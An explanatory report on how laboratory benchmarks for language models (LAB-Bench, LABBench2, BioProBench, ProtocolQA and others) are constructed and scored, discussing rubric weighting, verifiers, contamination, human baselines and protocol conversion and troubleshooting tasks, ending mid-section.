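# What laboratory benchmarks of language models measure and what they omit

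## How a laboratory benchmark is built and scored

A laboratory benchmark is a fixed set of tasks drawn from the work of experimental scientists, with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply. Many models can also read images and files. A model may answer in a single reply or run as an agent, which uses tools such as web search or its own code, receives the results and continues over many steps.

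Most of the tasks come from the wet lab, where people handle physical samples such as cells, bacteria or DNA in solution. Work done only on a computer belongs to the dry lab. Wet-lab scientists follow protocols, which are written procedures that list materials, steps, quantities and timings. A benchmark might include a protocol with a hidden mistake, a picture of a failed experiment, or a request for a plan.

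A benchmark's construct is the ability its makers want to measure. The score can fail to reflect that ability without anyone noticing. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks which found that the ability, the task and the scoring metric routinely fail to match.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has source material, an input that the model receives, a required form of answer, a grader and a metric.

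Many benchmark makers pay experts to write the tasks. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) has 750 life-science tasks, which 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote for OpenAI. Experts write answerable questions, but the problems they think up may differ from those that arise in the lab. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore based *BenchBench-Protocol* on records. They work mainly at Benchling, whose software scientists use to keep their protocols, and they compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had later modified in that software. Each difference supplied a question and the material for marking the answer.

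Gamow LabBench is a set of 20 tasks that the company Gamow Labs built from laboratory archives. According to *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the makers find a recorded decision and assemble the records that existed at that moment, leaving the decision out. They turn the decision into 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, rework any task that a model solves trivially, and have biologists check the result. The reworking makes the set harder, and BenchBench-Protocol's makers also selected for difficulty, so a score of 50% on either set does not mean that a model fails half of a laboratory's everyday requests.

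OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because figures selected for publication may lack the ambiguity of daily lab work.

Besides writing the question, a benchmark's makers decide whether the model gets a DNA sequence in the prompt, gets it in a file or has to find it in a database, and whether it may search the web or run code. These decisions greatly affect scores. On the leaderboard of Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, a suite of biology tasks described below, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.345 without tools and 0.609 with tools and a high reasoning setting. The makers also decide whether the model may ask questions. In LifeSciBench, the model receives the task once and gives one final response, so it can't ask what equipment is available, as a scientist's assistant normally would.

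The form of an answer largely determines how it can be graded. An answer key is enough for a letter or a number, and a program can check a design in a machine-readable format. A page of advice has to be read and judged. Human experts are slow and expensive, so a model grader usually does this instead. A model grader is a language model that marks another model's answer against written criteria.

The same answers can produce very different published scores, depending on the metric used to summarize the marks. Liu and colleagues report both a mean score, which counts partial credit, and a pass rate, the share of tasks on which an answer earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, had a mean score of 0.576 and a pass rate of 36.1%. On 109 tasks, it averaged at least half the points but passed in fewer than one in five attempts.

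A model's score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) gave each model ten tries at each of 50 DNA-assembly tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27.0% of its attempts but solved 72% of the tasks at least once. The higher figure matters only to a user who can pick out a good plan from the ten.

A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring refusals. BenchBench-Protocol gives a refused or misformatted answer zero. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of the time and the open model GLM 5.2 misformatted 12.1% of its answers, so their scores partly reflect refusals and formatting errors rather than laboratory reasoning. Brueckner and colleagues instead drew 200 requests from real users of a scientific agent and kept only the 178 that all nine of their models completed. This tests every model on the same tasks, but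 it excludes topics on which some models decline to help.

### Five ways of scoring

**Multiple choice** is the cheapest method and the easiest to reproduce. It measures whether a model picks the right option, not whether it would produce that answer unaided. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test with four options, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, some of them written by a language model, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. Wrong options evidently tend to look different from right ones. None of these were laboratory questions, but the weakness lies in the format, so multiple-choice laboratory benchmarks can share it.

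**Short free answers** replace the options with a phrase or number that the model writes, and a grader checks it against a reference answer. Matching answers is much easier for a model grader than judging correctness without a reference. On mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify, Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method agreed with the true result, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A large model acting as judge reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 when it only had to match answers. The multiple-choice version of the test reached 0.26. Short free answers only work for questions with one right answer, because the grader cannot credit a sound alternative that the question writer did not foresee. They also do not measure how the model arrived at its answer.

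**Weighted rubrics** serve for questions with many acceptable answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with a weight for each. LifeSciBench has about 25 criteria per task: one rubric, for an analysis of tumour tissue, gives ten points for recognising which groups of measurements come from tumour and one point for a correct percentage. In BenchBench-Protocol the grader gives each criterion a mark of 0, 1 or 2, where 1 is partial credit, and the normalized score is

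S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ its mark. The 2 in the denominator is the highest possible mark, so S runs from 0 to 1.

An invented case shows what the formula does. A scientist wants to move a dye-based protein measurement from test tubes to a small plate, and to use a new buffer. The rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points earned | Points possible |
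|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales the volumes to the plate | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepares new reference samples | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Notices that the new buffer contains a detergent that reacts with the dye | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | | 13 | 20 |

The answer scores 13/20, or 65%, even though it ruins the experiment, because the detergent colours every sample and makes the readings meaningless. A weighted sum lets credit for one part of an answer make up for a loss in another, even when a success in one part of the experiment can't make up for a failure in another. The score also depends heavily on the author's weights. If the 5 and the 2 were swapped, the same answer would score 7/20, or 35%.

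Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure this weakness with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion and meeting all the others. In the invented rubric, an answer that misses only the detergent keeps 80%, which would also clear LifeSciBench's pass mark of 70%. Aich and colleagues examined 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and found that 10 put more weight on the less essential criteria. A language model playing expert roles judged which criteria were essential, so the count is only as reliable as that model's judgement. None of the rubrics concerned a laboratory.

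One way to keep polished but useless answers from scoring well is to make some criteria mandatory. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a test of professional problems such as contract negotiations, gives zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. When models scored zero on a problem, they still met roughly half of the remaining criteria, so a plain sum would have given them partial credit. But this rule gives a near miss the same score as nonsense, and it works only if the benchmark's author knows in advance which errors are fatal.

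Rubric scores also depend on the grader. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared model graders with human ones and found agreement about 20 percentage points higher for yes-or-no marks than for marks on three levels. BenchBench-Protocol uses three levels. Sivakumar and colleagues had a second model regrade 20 of its tasks. The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time, but the second raised the average score from 41.4% to 47.1%. The paper describes the graders as not significantly different, which seems inconsistent with its own interval for the shift, 3.8 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero. The ranking of the nine models barely changed. Brueckner and colleagues, using three graders, also found that the ranking of the systems was more stable than their scores. A claim that one model beats another by a wide margin is therefore safer than a claim that a model has reached some absolute standard.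 Neither comparison of model graders shows whether a scientist would have given the same marks.

**Computational verifiers** are programs that check an answer, for example by simulating the design it proposes. BenchBench-Cloning uses one for molecular cloning, the routine work of assembling pieces of DNA into a small ring called a plasmid. The model writes its plan in a formal language with 42 operations, and a simulator executes it. The plan passes if it runs and ends in one isolated product that matches a hidden target sequence. Any valid route counts, so the method avoids the main fault of the answer key, and the score does not depend on a grader's taste.

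A verifier checks only what it has been programmed to check. The simulator can reject a plan for incompatible DNA ends, but it cannot detect a contaminated reagent or an unsteady hand. A correct construction also does not show that the experiment was worth doing. In one BenchBench-Cloning task, from a separate set in which models choose which pieces of DNA an experiment needs, 38 of 39 submissions had four correctly built constructs, with every assembly step working. None had the fifth, a control needed to rule out a rival explanation. A check of the individual steps would have passed nearly all the submissions, but they failed because the task's scoring required the control.

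Some benchmarks combine scoring methods. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) uses a program to set the official score by comparing the final answer with a fixed scheme, and uses rubric marks only to find where a run went wrong.

**Measured physical results** come from carrying out the model's proposal and reading an instrument. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 proposed experiments and an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran them. The task was to make protein more cheaply in a mixture without living cells, and the production cost fell by 40%. A measured result reflects everything that happened to the samples, including effects that no rubric author would have listed. It therefore does not isolate the model's contribution from that of the robots, reagents and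 staff. The 40% figure alone also does not show how much another way of choosing the experiments would have saved.

Physical tests are also rare because they require so much expertise, time and equipment. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for testing models on simulated biological systems. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, also built virtual worlds with mock instruments, and states that these are not wet labs.

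### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, the best-known suite in the field, with 2,457 questions in eight categories. FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* announcement lists them as finding facts in papers; finding facts in databases; finding facts in supplementary files; handling DNA and protein sequences; reading figures; reading tables; working with protocols; and 41 hard cloning scenarios. All the questions were multiple choice, because FutureHouse did not consider models reliable enough to grade open answers in most categories. It acknowledged that this format let models score above chance by ruling out unlikely options and guessing.

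At release, nearly every model did far worse than the human comparison group, although the humans could use tools and the models could not. The cloning scenarios were so laborious that the human evaluators often skipped them, so the human score, which models have since passed, was probably too low.

FutureHouse also kept 20% of the questions private to guard against contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data or search results. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on comparable private ones, contamination is probably the reason. Gamow LabBench also guards against contamination, by using unpublished laboratory records. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for errors.

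Within two years, parts of LAB-Bench were saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. OpenAI introduced GeneBench-Pro, a test of genetic data analysis, in 2026 and thought it might be saturated by the end of that year. At its introduction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the tasks, whereas GPT-5 had scored below 5% when work on the original GeneBench began.

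Laurent (2026) announced the successor, *LABBench2*, in February 2026 with 1,892 tasks. The May 2026 paper, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), lists 1,912. The new suite replaces multiple choice with written answers, and a model grader compares most of them with a reference. When many answers can be right, as in designing the short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction, a verifier simulates the reaction instead. The marking appears to be stable. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page reports that a June 2026 rerun with GPT-5.2 came within four percentage points of the published accuracy on all six parts tested.

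LAB-Bench gave the model the relevant figure, table or sequence. Some versions of LABBench2 tasks give it the whole paper, while others give it only the question, so it must find the source itself. LABBench2 also adds tasks on patents and clinical trials, and a test that asks the model to identify why experts excluded a study from a review.

Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the fall to open answers and more realistic context. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, because most of the questions were also new, and the protocol tasks used longer and more complex texts.

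Guessing accounts for part of the drop. If a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, it scores 55% on multiple choice but 40% on open questions, even though its knowledge is the same.

LABBench2 presents the same tables in three ways, which makes the effect of context easier to isolate. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard, which covers models up to early 2026, the best score was 0.95 when the model received an image of the table, 0.88 when it received the whole paper and 0.70 when it had to find the paper. A LABBench2 score for "table reading" is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with the version used.

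### The abilities behind the scores

A suite's average hides large differences between its parts, so it does not measure any particular ability. On the same leaderboard, the best score on each part ranged from 0.357 for planning a cloning experiment to 0.95 for reading a table from an image. *EAIRA* is a proposal from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States for testing models as research assistants. In it, Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) divide research into seven tasks, from posing a question to writing the report, and want evidence on each.

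For laboratory work a division into six abilities is useful. They differ in what the task supplies and what the model has to add.

| Ability | What the task supplies | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|
| Converting | A complete procedure | The same procedure in another form, such as robot code |
| Correcting and adapting | A procedure that is faulty or made for another purpose | The fault, or the change and its consequences for later steps |
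| Interpreting | A result, such as an image or a table of measurements | What the result supports and what it rules out |
| Designing | A question to settle | The experiment, with its controls and comparisons |
| Hypothesizing | Observations or background knowledge | A testable explanation or prediction that the task does not contain |
| Executing | A plan and a laboratory | A physical result |

Multiple choice, short answers, rubrics and verifiers can all test the first five, with the limits described above. Executing needs a laboratory and often tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. LABBench2 does not test execution. Laurent and colleagues list wet-lab execution among the aspects of real research that their suite simplifies, along with unclear goals and work that runs over days or weeks.

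## Converting a known procedure into steps or robot code

Protocol conversion means restating a given procedure in another form without changing what it does. The benchmark's makers assume the procedure is correct. The output may be a list of single actions, a script for a robot, or pseudocode, which looks like a computer program but is meant for people to read. A correct conversion keeps every operation, quantity and condition, in an order that gives the same result.

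Converting a procedure is a different task from writing or checking one. To write one from only a goal, such as measuring the protein in a sample, a model has to supply the steps the method needs. A model that checks a procedure fails if it faithfully copies a mistake, though the same copy would earn full marks in a conversion task.

Conversion still requires filling in details, because scientists write protocols for trained people and leave out routine actions. *ProtoAct* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) broke 22 public cell-culture protocols into the single physical actions that a robot arm would need. The 103 written steps became 910 actions, almost nine per step. For instance, an instruction to spin a tube may not mention the centrifuge lid, which a robot has to open.

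### How benchmarks compute accuracy

Most conversion benchmarks use a program to compare the model's version with a reference conversion that experts wrote or corrected. The program first matches operations, such as adding, mixing or heating. Precision (P) is the share of the model's operations that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's operations that appear in the model's version. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only when both are high.

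When the operations match, the program compares their parameters, such as volume, time and temperature. Some benchmarks require an exact match. Others measure how similar the two texts are. BLEU counts the sequences of words they share, and SciBERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close their meanings are.

The order of steps must be measured separately, commonly with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's sequence into the reference sequence. Dividing this distance by the number of steps in the reference gives a score where 0 is a perfect match. If the model swaps two neighbouring steps in a ten-step protocol, correcting the order takes two edits, so the score is 0.2.

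If the output is code, a simulator can also run it on a virtual robot. This catches commands that do not exist and movements that the robot cannot make.

A tenfold serial dilution of food dye shows what these measures can miss. The scientist puts 900 microlitres of water into each of five tubes and adds 100 microlitres of dye solution to the first. After mixing, 100 microlitres from the first tube go into the second, and so on down the row. One way to write this for a robot has ten parameters:

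| Operation | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Add water | Liquid: water; volume: 900 µl; tubes: 1 to 5 |
| Transfer | First source: dye solution; volume: 100 µl; destination: next tube |
| Mix | Volume: 500 µl; strokes: 10 |
| Change the pipette tip | When: after every transfer |
| Repeat | Number of rounds: 5 |

Suppose the model writes 1,000 microlitres of water instead of 900. Every operation is present and in the right order, and nine of the ten parameters are correct. A simulator wouldn't report an error either, because 1,100 microlitres fit in an ordinary small tube. But each round dilutes the dye elevenfold instead of tenfold. After five rounds, the dye in the last tube is at (10/11)⁵, or about 62%, of the intended concentration.

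A model that wrote nine mixing strokes instead of ten would also score 90%, with no visible difference in the tubes. The score also depends on which values the benchmark's makers count. If they count only the volumes of the five water additions and the five transfers, the wrong amount of water makes five of the ten values wrong, and the score drops to 50%.

### The first tests, in 2023

*LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (Inagaki, Kato and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could program the OT-2, an open-source pipetting robot, to replace the liquid in which cells were growing. Each script was run in a simulator. If the script failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to a total of five attempts.

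| Instructions | Model | Succeeded at once | Succeeded within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-3.5 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Step by step | GPT-4 | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| Goal only | GPT-3.5 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Goal only | GPT-4 | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Only the step-by-step version tests the conversion of a known procedure. In the version that gave only the goal, the model had to choose the washing liquid and the volumes itself. Four of GPT-4's five failures on the goal-only version happened because OpenAI's service was busy, so the gap between the two versions is smaller than it looks.

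A script counted as successful if the simulator raised no error. When Inagaki and colleagues tried a longer published protocol, a close look showed that the script avoided errors without carrying out the operations. A simulator can therefore catch code that fails to run, but someone still has to compare working code with the protocol.

In *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 turned 100 public biology protocols into pseudocode, and a laboratory scientist checked the results line by line. The scientist left 59 unchanged, edited one to three lines in 24, and more than three in 17. The most common fault was a missing unit, which a competent scientist could usually supply. More serious faults included missing details of a complicated step and ingredients left out of a solution.

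BioPlanner's scores, however, measure how well models write a procedure rather than how well they convert a known one. The corrected pseudocode became the answer key for a test in which a model received only a title, a short description and a list of permitted functions, and had to reconstruct the procedure. GPT-4's precision and recall for functions were both around 90%. Its order score, where lower is better, rose from 0.40 with the list in its original order to 0.72 when O'Donoghue and colleagues shuffled it. Some of GPT-4's apparent planning ability therefore came from the order of the list.

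### BioProBench

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. It uses language models and fixed rules to turn 26,933 protocols from six online sources into more than 550,000 task instances of five types. Biologists reviewed a random 10%. The models being tested answered about 1,000 held-out examples of each type.

| Task | Instances | What the model does | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
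| Question answering | 79,869 | Picks a quantity, setting or instruction from five options | 70.3% correct |
| Step ordering | 79,098 | Puts shuffled steps back in order | 51.8% exactly right |
| Error correction | 157,882 | Decides whether a step contains an error | 64.8% correct |
| Generation | 183,392 | Writes a protocol from an instruction | 42.8% of reference steps covered |
| Reasoning | 78,824 | Sets out its reasoning about an error or a protocol | 68.5% correct on errors |

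None of these tasks requires a complete conversion, although question answering and step ordering test skills that conversion needs. About half the steps in the error task are correct, so guessing would score about 50%. The next section covers tests with inserted errors.

Scores on the ordering task depend heavily on the metric. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the whole sequence in only 51.8% of cases, but its Kendall's tau was 0.81. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of steps in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so roughly nine in ten pairs were right. Swapping two adjacent steps fails exact match but lowers Kendall's tau only slightly, whether the swap ruins the experiment or is harmless, as when two solutions can be made in either order.

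The generation score is harder to interpret. A reference step counts as covered if the text of any step in the model's version meets a similarity threshold of 0.7, where 1 is the closest possible match. Liu and colleagues conclude that models omit or garble more than half of the essential steps. That may be too harsh, because a model can split one step into three correct ones that each resemble the original only slightly. The measure can also be too lenient, since a step with the wrong volume can still be worded almost identically. These results come from models available by spring 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

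### Readable steps and working code

By 2026, the best models could convert some kinds of protocol into structured steps almost perfectly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation*, used 30 protocols for ELISA, a test that measures a substance with the help of antibodies. They came from the manuals of commercial kits. The model turned each one into structured steps, and a program with fixed rules turned the steps into robot commands. The accuracy formula covers both stages:

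A = [max(C₁ − P₁, 0) + max(C₂ − P₂, 0)] / (T₁ + T₂)

The subscript 1 stands for the structured steps and 2 for the robot commands. C is the number of correct items, T is the number of items in the reference, and P is the number of items in unneeded steps that the model added. Subtracting P stops a model from gaining marks by listing every conceivable step. If the dilution script had nine of its ten parameters right but included an unneeded heating step with two parameters, that stage would earn 9 − 2 = 7 of its 10 points.

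GPT-5 scored 0.998, GPT-4.1 scored 0.931 and the small model GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.069. These scores measure the model and the rules combined. GPT-5 was less accurate when it wrote the robot commands itself, mainly because it broke rules about pipette tips and positions or put steps in the wrong order. Choi and colleagues also had language models approve or reject the conversions, and found that GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick approved too readily, so a model's approval is weaker evidence than a comparison with an expert's reference.

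Cell-culture protocols gave similar results. Seven models working within ProtoAct had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 for actions and 0.91 to 0.96 for parameter names. The best order score was 0.09, or about four edits in an average protocol of 44 actions. ProtoAct supplies annotated examples, a list of permitted actions and the user's own notes, so Liu and colleagues measured a whole system here too. The differences between models mean little because there were only 20 test protocols, with large variation between them.

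Writing code for a particular machine is harder. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports results on 294 tasks that required turning protocols into code. General-purpose models scored 77 to 86 for the quality of their protocols, but under 35% of their outputs passed checks that a machine could safely run them.

The knowledge that models lack is often about the equipment. In *PRISM* (2026), six models each wrote a robot protocol without feedback. GPT-5 matched the correct sequence exactly. Other models got most of the basic structure right but left out extra operations that certain devices need before use.

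People find this kind of programming hard too. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents did better than the median human expert at writing code for liquid-handling robots. Scripts most often stopped because of errors in details such as the exact name of a plate type, which the model corrected once it saw the error message. A low pass rate at the first attempt can therefore understate how useful a model is to someone who can run the script and report the error.

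### Starting from imperfect protocols

Real protocols contain mistakes, which ordinary conversion tests leave out by design. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that repairs a protocol, converts it into standard actions and then assigns each part to a device or a person. The paper tests these stages separately, so readers can see where failures occur.

The repair stage uses 2,000 protocols with one deliberately inserted error each, 500 for each of four types: a missing step, a vague instruction, a wrong parameter or reagent, and an inconsistency between steps. It also uses 259 protocols with natural errors from iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition for student teams, which experts had corrected. The experts kept only protocols with one clear main defect and a defensible correction, so this set is still tidier than everyday laboratory work.

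LabCompiler named the right type of error in 66.9% of the 2,000 protocols with inserted errors and scored 46.9 out of 100 for its repairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working alone, scored 64.9% and 45.4. On the student protocols, which had natural errors, LabCompiler scored 54.4% and 45.8. A version of LabCompiler that could consult lessons from 400 practice errors scored 77.6% and 54.0 on the inserted errors, and 76.8% and 55.5 on the natural ones.

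Vague instructions had the lowest repair scores, perhaps partly because of how repairs were marked. In one example, "add 500 µl" of a salt solution becomes "add an appropriate amount". Nobody can recover the original volume from that sentence alone. LabCompiler is meant to leave such gaps for a person to settle, but an unresolved defect scores zero, so even a sensible request for the missing volume would apparently earn no points.

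The conversion into standard actions went far better. On 50 protocols, two model graders gave it 96.4 out of 100 for keeping the operations, 96.2 for the details and 94.6 for the relations between steps. Li and colleagues also reworded each protocol in ten ways that kept its meaning, and the results stayed almost the same. The rewording is a useful control because a faithful converter should not depend on an author's style.

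Performance dropped at the last stage. Experts had divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work, of which 376 suited a device and 267 needed a person.

| Measure | LabCompiler | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Units assigned to a suitable device or a person | 74.7% | 63.2% |
| Device units whose code passed the checks | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| Faithfulness of the code, out of 100 | 53.8 | 46.4 |

The last row counts a unit without executable code as zero, so the faithfulness score also depends on how often a system's code passed. Dividing that score by the share of units that passed gives a rough faithfulness score for working code of about 85 for LabCompiler and 92 for Claude Opus 5, the best single model on both measures. The comparison is loose because the two systems succeeded on different units, but LabCompiler's lead seems to come from producing more working code rather than more faithful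 code.

### What the score omits

A conversion score doesn't measure whether the procedure suits its purpose. A model that correctly converts the wrong test for a scientific question into robot code has still succeeded at the task as defined. LabCompiler's repair stage catches some defects within a protocol, but it doesn't evaluate the experiment's goal.

The score also does not show whether the procedure would work on real equipment. Even a correct instruction may be hard to carry out. In ProtoAct's simulated laboratory, the better of two robot-control models took out a petri dish in only 66 of 100 attempts. Choi and colleagues ran two converted protocols on their robot and both worked, but they reported only cases that had passed the model's check the first time. Li and colleagues state that their measures do not cover wet-lab results, and Brueckner and colleagues classify BioPlanner and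 BioProBench as tests of written procedures rather than their execution.

Most of these scores also don't reflect how serious an error is. A mistake's effect on the score can even depend on how the robot's commands are organised. In the ELISA study, washing a plate four times expands into 34 commands and reading the plate into 12. Leaving out the washing therefore loses almost three times as many command lines as leaving out the reading, although there is no result at all without the reading. LabCompiler's graders take some account of severity when they mark the standard actions. They give at most 3 out of 5 after a critical failure, so a conversion that could spoil the experiment can still receive up to 60% of the marks.

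For automation, however, faithful conversion is valuable on its own, because a laboratory that already trusts its protocol doesn't need a model to evaluate it. Scientists now translate protocols for their robots by hand each time they introduce or change a procedure. Many biologists can't use robots at all because they lack the programming skills. Reliable conversion would remove both obstacles. In an OpenAI experiment described later, a robot already worked from protocols in plain English.

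Such a laboratory needs to know how many whole protocols have no harmful errors, and an average over actions can hide this. If a model gets each action right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 10% of 44-action protocols will be perfect. At 99.8% per action, 92% would be. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster in difficult protocols, which leaves more of the others perfect. BioPlanner counted whole protocols directly and reported that 59 of 100 were left unedited, but that result dates from GPT-4.

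## Finding faults in a procedure and adapting it

Laboratories often have to work out why an experiment failed, or adapt a published protocol to their own samples or equipment. Conversion tests include neither task, because they start from a procedure that is presumed to be correct and to suit the laboratory as written. Benchmarks of protocol troubleshooting and protocol reasoning cover three different abilities needed for this work, and the food-dye dilution from the previous section shows how they differ.

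Suppose a benchmark's author alters a protocol so that the scientist uses the same pipette tip throughout, and tells the model that the last tube came out too dark. The model has to find the error. The author knows the answer for certain because they put the error there.

Diagnosing a natural failure is harder to turn into a test. If the last tube is again too dark but the written protocol is correct, the pipette may be delivering more than its setting, dye may have clung to the outside of a tip, or someone may have swapped two tubes. The scientist may never find out which of these happened. A useful answer ranks the likely causes and proposes a check to distinguish them, such as weighing the water the pipette delivers.

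Adapting a sound procedure means changing it for a new purpose and following the change through the later steps. Suppose a scientist asks to run the dilution in a plate whose wells hold only 300 microlitres. Dividing the water and dye volumes by five gives 180 and 20 microlitres, which keeps the dilution tenfold. But the protocol's mixing step involves drawing up 500 microlitres, and each well would contain only 200. Pipetting errors also matter more at the smaller volumes. If the pipette delivers 1 microlitre too much at each transfer, the last tube of the original series will be about 5% too strong, while the last well of the small series will be about 24% too strong. A good adaptation deals with both problems, even though the scientist mentioned neither.

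### How benchmark makers plant errors

ProtocolQA, one of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, uses well-known published protocols. The question writers introduced a gross error into each one, described the result of following the altered protocol, and asked how to fix it. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions for its risk assessments.

BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov released in 2024, adds harmless changes to its protocols as decoys. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open model, the protocols cover 11 techniques, and the model must find the mistake that would ruin the experiment while ignoring the decoys. A model that has memorized the published protocol could find a lone planted error by comparing the two texts, but with several changes it also has to identify which one matters.

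ProtocolQA2 is the 125-question successor to ProtocolQA in LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues hired experts to plant errors in protocols, some of them unpublished. Each error, such as a changed incubation temperature, would cause an unambiguous negative result. In some tasks, the model has to find the error in a document formatted like the published version.

TroubleshootingBench goes furthest in avoiding familiar text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions per protocol. Each question includes a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the protocol, such as poor technique for breaking up a sample, and describes the failure that followed. Other experts reviewed the 156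 questions.

### Scores and human baselines

OpenAI compares its models with the 80th percentile of a group of experts, the score that only about a fifth of them exceed. Because GPT-6 Astra declines some biology questions, OpenAI gives each model two scores, a lower one with refusals marked wrong and a higher one with refusals marked right.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Experts, 80th percentile | Size of expert group |
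|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA with short answers | 41.4% to 45.4% | 54% | 19 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% to 63.5% | 36.4% | 12 |

The model scores below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA and above it on TroubleshootingBench, however one counts the refusals. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, since ProtocolQA uses the better-known protocols. The difference may be due more to the experts than to the model. The TroubleshootingBench threshold may be low because scientists troubleshooting a colleague's private procedure lack the experience the colleague gained by using it. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile also depends on the scores of two or three people. A score above this threshold shows only that the model did better than experts who were new to the protocol and answered in writing.

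OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, which seems odd when the model gets about half the questions right. One possible explanation is that some of the described failures fit several mistakes, so even an excellent troubleshooter would sometimes name one the question's writer did not have in mind. The low expert scores are consistent with this.

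On BioLP-bench, the four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 12.5% and 25.0%, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at the top. Graduate students had scored 38% and OpenAI's o1-preview 36% in 2024. The open models are far from the strongest available, so their scores are little evidence of what the best models can now do. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81% and human experts 79%. Both tests use planted errors, yet people and o1-preview scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, so a score on either test means little without a human score for comparison. For ProtocolQA2, Laurent and colleagues report no human baseline.

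### One planted error and a real failure

Each ProtocolQA2 question ends with an instruction to return only a single important error, which Laurent and colleagues added because models tend to suggest several changes. The instruction makes marking fair, since a list of ten suspects would often include the planted error, but it also removes much of what makes diagnosis difficult.

A test that allows one guess per question can give two people the same score even when one would be much better at finding faults in the laboratory. If a failure has three possible causes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, someone who knows these odds will guess right half the time, and so will someone who knows only the most common cause. But if each cause has its own reliable check, the first person will find the answer after one or two checks, while the second is stuck whenever the first guess is wrong.

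Every protocol in ProtocolQA2 also contains an error, and the model can assume this when it answers. In a real failure, the protocol may be correct and the cause may be an old reagent. ProtocolQA2 doesn't penalise a model that would find fault with any protocol. The error task in BioProBench does penalise false alarms, because about half of its steps are correct, but the model judges only one step at a time.

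Finally, a planted error has to produce a clear result, so subtle faults that only make an experiment less reliable are unlikely to appear. Natural errors can also be harder to recognise. In the tests by Li and colleagues, LabCompiler identified the type of error less often in the student protocols than in those with planted errors, until it could consult lessons from practice errors. The gap may partly reflect unfamiliar kinds of mistake. Even the student protocols leave out the hardest cases, because they can't include failures that nobody ever explained.

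### Fixing and extending are different skills

*System Card: Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports one score for finding and fixing errors in molecular biology protocols and another for taking a protocol from the web and extending it. Benchling made the second test. The models could search the web in both tests.

| Model | Fixing errors | Extending a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.7% | 68.1% |
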